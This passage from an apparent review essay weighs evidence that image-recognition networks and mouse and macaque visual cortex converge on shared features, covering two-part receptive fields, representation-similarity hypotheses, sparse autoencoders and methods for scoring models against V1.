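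Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The weights also split into a fine and a coarse component in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. This is better evidence than the pictures in *Zoom In* because it shows that the connections recur along with the units. But all of these are convolutional networks trained on photographs, and the researchers looked for a feature they had already chosen. A layer with hundreds of units has many chances to produce a match, and they did not count how many of InceptionV1's other features have no counterpart in other networks.

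### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

A possible biological counterpart comes from *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, February 2026), which examined how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response. Physiologists had mostly looked for such tolerance with gratings or other stimuli chosen in advance, so they could find only the kinds of tolerance they had thought to test for.

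Ding and colleagues used a model to search for images. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 neurons through a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron fires. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. This network, a digital twin of the recorded neurons, can test millions of images, far more than a mouse could be shown. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to 100 photographs kept out of training was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

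For each neuron they studied, they used the twin to find the single image with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 more images that differed as much as possible from one another but still drove the neuron strongly. An earlier version of the paper, Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, gives the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

$$L=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\;0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j).$$

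Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the response to the best single image, $d$ is the distance between two images in pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts. An image that reaches 80% of the best response gets a penalty of 0.05 inside the sum. Above 85% there is no penalty, so the algorithm can keep making the image less like the others.

As expected, the method produced 20 nearly identical Gabor patches for simulated simple cells, and patches with the same orientation and spatial frequency but different phases for simulated complex cells. Some mouse neurons resembled one or the other, but many had a receptive field in two parts. All 20 images had the same pattern in one part and pieces taken from different places in a single texture in the other.

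Because the images came from a model, Ding and colleagues tested them in living mice. They trained the twin overnight and showed the images to the same mice the next day. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat below the predicted 85%. Another comparison used images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel. Random alterations of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and similar patches of photographs produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerate some changes to the best image better than others that are smaller pixel by pixel.

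The researchers also built images directly from the two-part description, with a fixed pattern in one region and random pieces of a texture in the other. These produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% when texture filled the whole receptive field. Blanking out the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33%, so both parts contribute.

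The link to high-low frequency detectors is that the fixed and variable parts often prefer different spatial frequencies. In about 77% of 1,200 neurons from six mice, the variable part preferred higher spatial frequencies (finer detail) than the fixed part, and in about 5% the fixed part preferred the higher ones. Ding and colleagues also took bird outlines from photographs and filled the bird and the background with gratings. For 99% of the neurons, the most effective image contained a boundary between two gratings. The gratings differed only in spatial frequency for 39% of neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single grating with no boundary.

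### How far the mouse result supports universality

The frequency results come from the digital twin's predictions, while the recordings confirmed that the two-part images drive real neurons. The twin is itself a convolutional network, the kind of system in which researchers first saw high-low frequency detectors, so the frequency preference could in principle come from the twin rather than the neurons. Ding and colleagues trained twins on simulated simple and complex cells and found almost no difference in frequency between the two parts, which makes that less likely. They also got similar images from a twin with a different architecture. Still, a direct test would vary the difference in frequency between the two parts while recording from the animal.

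The mouse neurons also match the network units less closely than the shared description suggests. InceptionV1's detectors take their input from units that respond to fine or coarse patterns in general, but the mouse neurons are more selective. Replacing a neuron's preferred texture with one that suited another neuron reduced its response to 74%, and replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55%. In their discussion, Ding and colleagues wrote that such a frequency bias "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision, but they did not run the same analysis on units from an image-recognition network.

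The April 2025 version of the preprint makes a stronger claim in its abstract, which says that similar patterns "strongly activate certain units in artificial neural networks" and presents this as a sign of universal visual representations. But its results and methods sections describe no experiment on such units, and its discussion relies on the work of Schubert and colleagues. The published paper's abstract omits the sentence.

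The feature's novelty in biology is also debatable. In 1993, Zhou and Baker reported neurons in cat visual cortex that respond to changes in contrast without a change in average brightness. Andreas Tolias, who led the mouse study, told the University of Göttingen that differences in texture and spatial frequency are the signals needed to separate an object from its background. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test whether mice use these neurons to tell objects from their backgrounds. The study covers only mice, and Ding and colleagues leave the comparison with monkeys to future work.

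The universality hypothesis covers circuits as well as features, but the biological evidence for circuits is thinner. Ding and colleagues used a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a microscopic map of the connections between its neurons. They scored each neuron's tolerance on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Receiving neurons scored 0.16 higher on average than the neurons that sent them signals. For nearby pairs that could have connected but had not, the difference was 0.14. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells build tolerance by combining less tolerant inputs, although the effect is small and based on only 19 sending neurons. Nobody has shown that a mouse neuron gets its two-part field by combining fine and coarse inputs, as InceptionV1 does.

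The test in *Zoom In* has therefore partly succeeded. A feature that researchers described in networks in 2020 has a recognisable counterpart in mouse V1, which is stronger evidence than the older resemblance between simple cells and first-layer filters. Some researchers already saw a trend before the paper came out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, counts network discoveries that foreshadow results in neuroscience as evidence for "a very strong version of the universality hypothesis", but one loose match in one species seems too little to support such a strong version.

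### Similar representations without matching units

A broader form of the convergence claim is about how networks organise images overall. Two networks can organise them in the same way even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

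To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues gave two networks the same set of items and found each item's nearest neighbours in each network. They scored each item by the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common, then averaged the scores. If three of an item's ten neighbours appear on both lists, it scores 0.3. Among 78 image networks, those that performed well on many tasks resembled one another more than those that performed poorly did. The researchers also compared image networks with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled an image network's arrangement of the pictures.

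They offered several reasons to expect this. A network that must solve many tasks has fewer workable solutions open to it, larger networks are more likely to find a good solution that exists, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised type of network that learns which observations occur close together. If $f(x)$ is the network's representation of observation $x$, training leads to

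$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle \approx \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where the left side measures the similarity of two representations, $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the observations occur together, and $c$ is a constant. Two things that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get a logarithm of about 1.4, while two unrelated things get 0. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event in the world without loss, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities.

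Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the condition does not hold in practice, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged. The similarity between language and image networks was also low, reaching about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, so the overlap is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences, and the answer depends partly on the choice of similarity measure. Their experiments compared networks only with each other, and they relied on earlier studies for evidence about brains.

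In *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University compared image networks with each other and with the human brain. They broke down the activity of many networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions, each a weighted combination of units. A dimension counts as universal if other networks' activity predicts it well. Chen and Bonner also measured how closely each dimension matched activity in the visual cortex of people who looked at photographs in a brain scanner.

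The dimensions that recurred across networks also matched the brain best. Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the human brain. This held for networks with different architectures and tasks, which counts against the idea that a network resembles the brain only because engineers gave it a brain-like design or goal.

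The result supports only a limited kind of convergence between brains and networks. Fewer than ten dimensions are a small part of what a network represents, and the rest may be peculiar to that network. Brain scanners also average over many neurons at each point, so the data cannot show whether individual neurons share features with individual units. Two systems could share these broad dimensions and still differ in the fine-grained features that Olah and colleagues meant.

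### Sparse autoencoders and language models

Comparing individual features is difficult because many units don't correspond to a single feature. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They suspected that networks spread features across shared units to represent more of them. Language models have the same problem, and researchers have addressed it with a version of the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field applied to photographs.

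A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in the activity $x$ of one layer of a language model instead of a patch of pixels. It rebuilds $x$ from a learned set of patterns $d_i$, with coefficients $a_i$ that are mostly zero. In a common version, training minimises

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

The two terms have the same roles as in Olshausen and Field's model. The main difference is that the autoencoder calculates each coefficient in one step from learned weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, instead of searching for the best value. Each pattern is a candidate feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

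In its 2023 notes, Anthropic worried that nobody knew how many features to look for, since looking for too many might split one real feature into several. It was also unsure whether such methods reveal the "fundamental truth" of a model or only a convenient view of it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same text, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. Simpler autoencoders with a penalty like the one above shared more. If two language models appear to have different features, much of the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders.

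## The case for partial convergence

Mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields are one sign that V1 does more than a bank of Gabor filters could. Researchers measure how much more by testing how well a model predicts V1's responses to images not used to fit it. The results give some support to a third interpretation of the resemblance, in which brains and networks share certain features because they work under some of the same conditions, and differ systematically where the conditions differ.

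### Scoring a model against V1

As with the digital twin of mouse V1, researchers fit a model to most of an animal's responses and use it to predict the rest. No model can predict them perfectly, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same image. Researchers therefore repeat the test images to estimate this noise, and score the model only on the variation that the images cause. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, use the fraction of explainable variance explained:

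$$\text{FEVE} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}-\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\text{Var}(r)-\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Here $\text{Var}(r)$ is the total variance of a neuron's responses, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance between repeats of the same image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error. Suppose the total variance is 10 and the noise variance is 6, which leaves 4 to explain. A model with an error of 7 leaves 1 of those 4 unexplained and scores 0.75. A perfect model would still have an error of 6 and would score 1.

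Scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers choose their neurons differently. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, kept all 355 macaque neurons in their test set, including unreliable ones. Their network's predictions had an average noise-corrected correlation of 0.556 with the recorded responses, which corresponds to roughly 31% of the explainable variance. For neurons that fired more than five times a second, the correlation was 0.69, or roughly 48% of the explainable variance.

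### Gabor models and deep networks

Du and colleagues recorded from 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice and analysed the 14,504 that responded reliably. Their Gabor model, which treated each neuron as a mixture of one simple cell and a matching complex cell, scored 0.21. A linear-nonlinear model, which applies a single filter of any shape and then a simple function such as a cut-off at zero, scored 0.31. Convolutional networks trained on the recordings scored 0.61 with one layer, 0.71 with two and 0.73 with four.

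Yet these neurons had Gabor-like receptive fields when Du and colleagues mapped them with a linear method. The two findings are compatible because a map and a score measure different things. A map is the best linear summary of what a neuron responds to, and with enough data it can look clean even if the linear part accounts for a small share of the response. Jones and Palmer showed that Gabor functions fit the maps of cat simple cells, but a good fit doesn't show how much of a neuron's response to photographs the map explains. For most of these mouse neurons, the map explains little of that response.

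Macaque neurons are also hard to predict with classical models. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield and colleagues tested 166 neurons from two monkeys on photographs and on textures made from those photographs. Deep networks outperformed both linear-nonlinear models and a bank of Gabor-like filters, and the best network explained 51.6% of the explainable variance. Du and colleagues later reached 56% on the same recordings with a model that had only two layers.

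Some of the gap comes from neurons that prefer patterns more complicated than an edge. In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues showed two macaques thousands of black-and-white shapes, including bars, gratings, curves, corners and crosses. They classed a neuron as higher-order if its best response to the other shapes was more than twice its best response to bars and gratings. In one monkey, small convolutional networks beat the best generalised linear models (a family that includes linear-nonlinear models) by 34% for orientation-tuned neurons and by 52% for higher-order ones.

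The networks' lead over Gabor models also depended on the images. For orientation-tuned neurons in the same monkey, it was 27% when Zhang and colleagues used only bars and gratings, and 49% when they used every shape. Gabor models therefore look best on bars and gratings, the kind of stimulus that first suggested them.

### Which layer predicts V1 best

Cadena and colleagues' best model used features from VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers trained to classify photographs, not on brain data. They fitted each neuron's responses to a weighted combination of the units in one layer. The first layer explained 31% of the explainable variance. This rose to a peak of 51.6% at the fifth layer and then fell steadily. Zhang and colleagues also got their best overall results from the fifth layer.

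VGG-19's first layer is a poor match for V1, but its filters, like VGG11's, are too small to hold a striped patch, so it is a poor stand-in for AlexNet's first layer in the comparison with simple cells. Units in VGG-19's fifth layer have receptive fields of about 0.68 degrees, close to the size of the monkeys'. When Cadena and colleagues enlarged or shrank the images, the best-matching layer shifted towards the one with receptive fields of the right size, although the fifth layer at the original scale remained the best match overall.

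One group concluded that a good model of V1 needs at least four nonlinear steps. Du and colleagues needed only two layers, with first-layer filters 25 pixels wide. The number of layers evidently depends on how engineers build the network, so treating it as the number of steps in the brain is risky.

The two-layer model also suggests where the resemblance ends. Du and colleagues could cut its first layer to 16 filters with little loss, and these were Gabor-like or centre-surround. Filters learned from one mouse worked about as well for another. The second layer needed about 320 filters when one model covered all the neurons. Small models of single neurons used an average of 32 second-layer filters in mice but only 7 in monkeys. Du and colleagues suggest that the model's first layer may correspond to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay before V1. If they are right, the usual comparison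 matches first-layer filters with the wrong stage of the visual system.

### Networks with random weights

If an untrained network predicted V1 as well as a trained one, learning would explain little of the match. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained network predicted V1 better than a trained one in brain scans of people looking at photographs. Its author withdrew much of that claim in November 2026. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the untrained network's advantage to a step in the data processing.

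The original analysis measured how differently V1 responded to each pair of images, did the same for the network, and correlated the two lists of differences. Each point in a brain scan has its own average response. If researchers leave these averages in, V1's list mainly reflects how strongly each image drives V1 as a whole, which depends on the image's contrast. An untrained network's list reflects overall response strength even more, so it matches V1's list well for an uninteresting reason. Removing the averages cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger also predicted that leaving them in would create a lead in a second dataset, and it did in all eight people.

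When Leutenegger instead fitted the networks' first-layer features to the scans, the trained network gave the better fit in both datasets. Learning therefore seems to bring the first layer closer to V1, even though networks with frozen random filters can classify small photographs just as well. But the margin is weak evidence that the networks and V1 share features. A baseline that recorded only the brightness and contrast of each part of the image fit the scans better than every network did, and in the second dataset the networks reached only 10–15% of a conservative estimate of the best possible score.

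### Comparing the filters directly

Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, compared first-layer filters with macaque receptive fields one by one. They used three versions of AlexNet:

- The standard version learned from labelled photographs.
- The adversarially trained version learned from labelled photographs with small alterations chosen to mislead it.
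- The layerwise version had no labels. Each layer learned separately to respond alike to two slightly altered copies of a patch, while keeping its outputs uncorrelated with one another.

Parthasarathy and colleagues converted the 64 filters of each network to greyscale, fitted Gabor functions, dropped the filters that fitted badly and compared the rest with Ringach's macaque data. No network fully matched the monkeys. The standard network's filters tended to have too high a frequency and too narrow a bandwidth, so they had too many stripes. Ringach had found the same mismatch with sparse coding and ICA. The layerwise network came closest in the proportions of its filters, the number of blob-like filters and the distribution of phases, which in the monkeys cluster near 0 and 90 degrees. It did not reproduce the phase distribution exactly.

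All three networks had the same basic design and learned from the same photographs, so image statistics alone cannot explain why their filters differ. Image statistics may explain why all three learned oriented filters, but finer details, such as how many stripes a filter has, also depend on the training goal.

The layerwise and adversarially trained networks predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons about equally well, even though the layerwise filters looked more like the monkeys'. Models with hand-built filters did better than any of the trained networks. One of these models, VOneNet, uses Gabor filters with parameters drawn from recordings of macaque V1. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters are too small.

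Differences in fitting probably explain why hand-built filters succeeded here while Gabor models scored poorly in mice. Du and colleagues allowed each neuron one simple cell and one complex cell, whereas Parthasarathy and colleagues let each neuron draw on a whole bank of filters at many positions, with one hand-built model producing 150,000 values per image. A large enough set of Gabor filters can approximate a response that no single Gabor filter describes. The images also differed, since the 102 neurons had seen only synthetic textures and matched noise.

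### What a good prediction leaves open

The same flexibility makes good predictions hard to interpret. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) warn that researchers typically use thousands of network units to predict each neuron, which risks overfitting and reveals little about how the neuron works. The score can also depend heavily on the fitting method. When Cadena and colleagues removed the constraints that favour a few neighbouring units, their model's score fell from 0.52 to 0.33 with the same network and neurons.

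Networks that work differently can also get similar scores. In Cadena and colleagues' study, a network trained to name objects did about as well as one trained directly on the recordings. At least one must differ from V1 in its internal steps, but the scores can't be used to tell which. Yerxa and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that their layerwise network still predicts V1, V2 and V4 better than standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet when the prediction for each neuron may draw on fewer units. That makes it harder to attribute the match to flexible fitting, but it is still a match between outputs.

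Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a general case against relying on such scores in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). In photographs, many properties occur together. Cats, for example, have a characteristic shape and texture, so a network that relies on texture could predict activity in a brain area that relies on shape. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to run experiments that vary one property at a time, as psychologists do, and argued that deep networks explain almost none of the results.

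Tal Golan and colleagues, who were among the modellers who replied, argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed experiment counts against one network, and researchers can build another that does better. They added that networks can make predictions for any image, including the stimuli in psychologists' experiments. This is a good defence of using networks in research, but it does not justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high score, and that inference was the main target of the criticism.

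### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers et al., 2026) makes the fullest case for partial convergence. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for instance, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but no red. The paper proposes that a system's representations depend on its senses, goals, resources and abilities. On this view, a network also has an Umwelt, set by its architecture, training data and objective, and two systems represent things alike where their constraints overlap.

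Bosch and colleagues accept oriented edge detectors as a classic shared solution. Humans, mice and various models have them because they break down natural images efficiently when energy is limited. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations might be common to all animals. But they reject the idea, found in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that every capable system is heading towards one best representation of the world.

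The two views disagree most clearly about how representations should differ between systems. If there is one best representation, a system departs from it because it has learned imperfectly, and the departures should be idiosyncratic noise. Bosch and colleagues call this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If representations instead depend on constraints, the differences should be systematic, and systems with similar constraints should differ from the rest in similar ways.

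Much of the evidence offered against universality comes from animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass. These differences are plainly adaptive, but they are weak evidence because supporters of universality can reply that animals with different senses receive different data. The comparison between people and networks is more relevant, because both can be given the same photographs. Most standard image networks rely more on texture than people do, and less on overall shape. Many networks make this same error, and random failures to learn would not produce it.

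Bosch and colleagues list differences between networks that start from different random weights as systematic. But such networks can have identical constraints in every other respect, so their differences look more like the noise that universality predicts.

Mouse and monkey V1 make a better test, because both contain Gabor-like receptive fields. Du and colleagues report that many mouse V1 neurons respond similarly to different samples of the same texture. Earlier work found that monkey V1 neurons show no more of this tolerance than simple filters would. In the models, mouse neurons pool over 10 to 25 degrees of the visual field and monkey neurons over less than one degree. Partial convergence predicts this pattern of a shared first step followed by different later steps. The comparison isn't clean, however, because the researchers recorded the two species with different methods and showed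 the mice several times as many images.

The hypothesis is hard to disprove, because a shared feature can always count as a sign of overlapping constraints and a missing one as a sign of different constraints. To make a prediction that could fail, researchers would have to say in advance which constraints matter for which features. Bosch and colleagues suggest starting with networks that have very different data, bodies and goals, to see how far the agreement with human brains extends. The networks in most studies learn from photographs that people took, often with categories that people named, so their agreement may come from this narrow sample.

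### How the measure affects apparent convergence

Even among ordinary networks, how much convergence researchers find depends on how they measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which large networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of units per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

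To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network many times, so that a picture no longer lined up with its own caption, and repeated the whole analysis each time. They took the score $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the raw score is 0.40 and $\tau$ is 0.30, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.14.

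They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. Before calibration, one common measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. For the measure based on shared nearest neighbours, which Huh and colleagues had used for their main results, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks therefore become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

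Gröger and colleagues see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It is also a form of partial convergence, but it does not specifically support Bosch and colleagues' explanation, because the analysis does not link the remaining differences to the networks' constraints. The study includes no brain data, but its warning also applies to comparisons between networks and brains, where researchers also tend to report the best-matching layer.

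### What would decide between the three readings

The image-statistics reading and the partial reading give similar accounts of why oriented filters appear, but they differ over how much other factors shape the filters. To test this, researchers could keep the images fixed and change the goal, the energy budget or the size of the network. If the filters and their fit to V1 stayed the same, image statistics would be enough to explain them. The three versions of AlexNet already suggest that image statistics don't fully explain the details, though nobody has run this test across a wide range of constraints.

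The universality hypothesis and the explanation based on image statistics differ on whether the first layer is a guide to deeper ones. The most useful evidence would come from picking units at random from the middle layers of one network and counting how many have counterparts, with similar connections, in other networks and in recorded neurons. If matches were about as common as in the first layer, that would favour universality. If they became rare as soon as tasks differed, that would suggest the first layer is a special case.

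The remaining dispute is over whether differences shrink as networks improve. The strong universality view predicts that they will, but there is little sign of this in V1 so far. Across the many networks that Parthasarathy and colleagues examined, accuracy at recognising objects was not positively related to how well the networks predicted V1. This result fits partial convergence better, but it could also mean that training on object recognition constrains early layers too little. A stronger test would train matched networks on what a mouse sees and on what a monkey sees, with goals suited to each animal. Partial convergence predicts that each network will fit its own species better, and that the gap will remain as both networks grow. If the gap closed instead, with both networks fitting both species better, that would be good evidence for a single shared solution.
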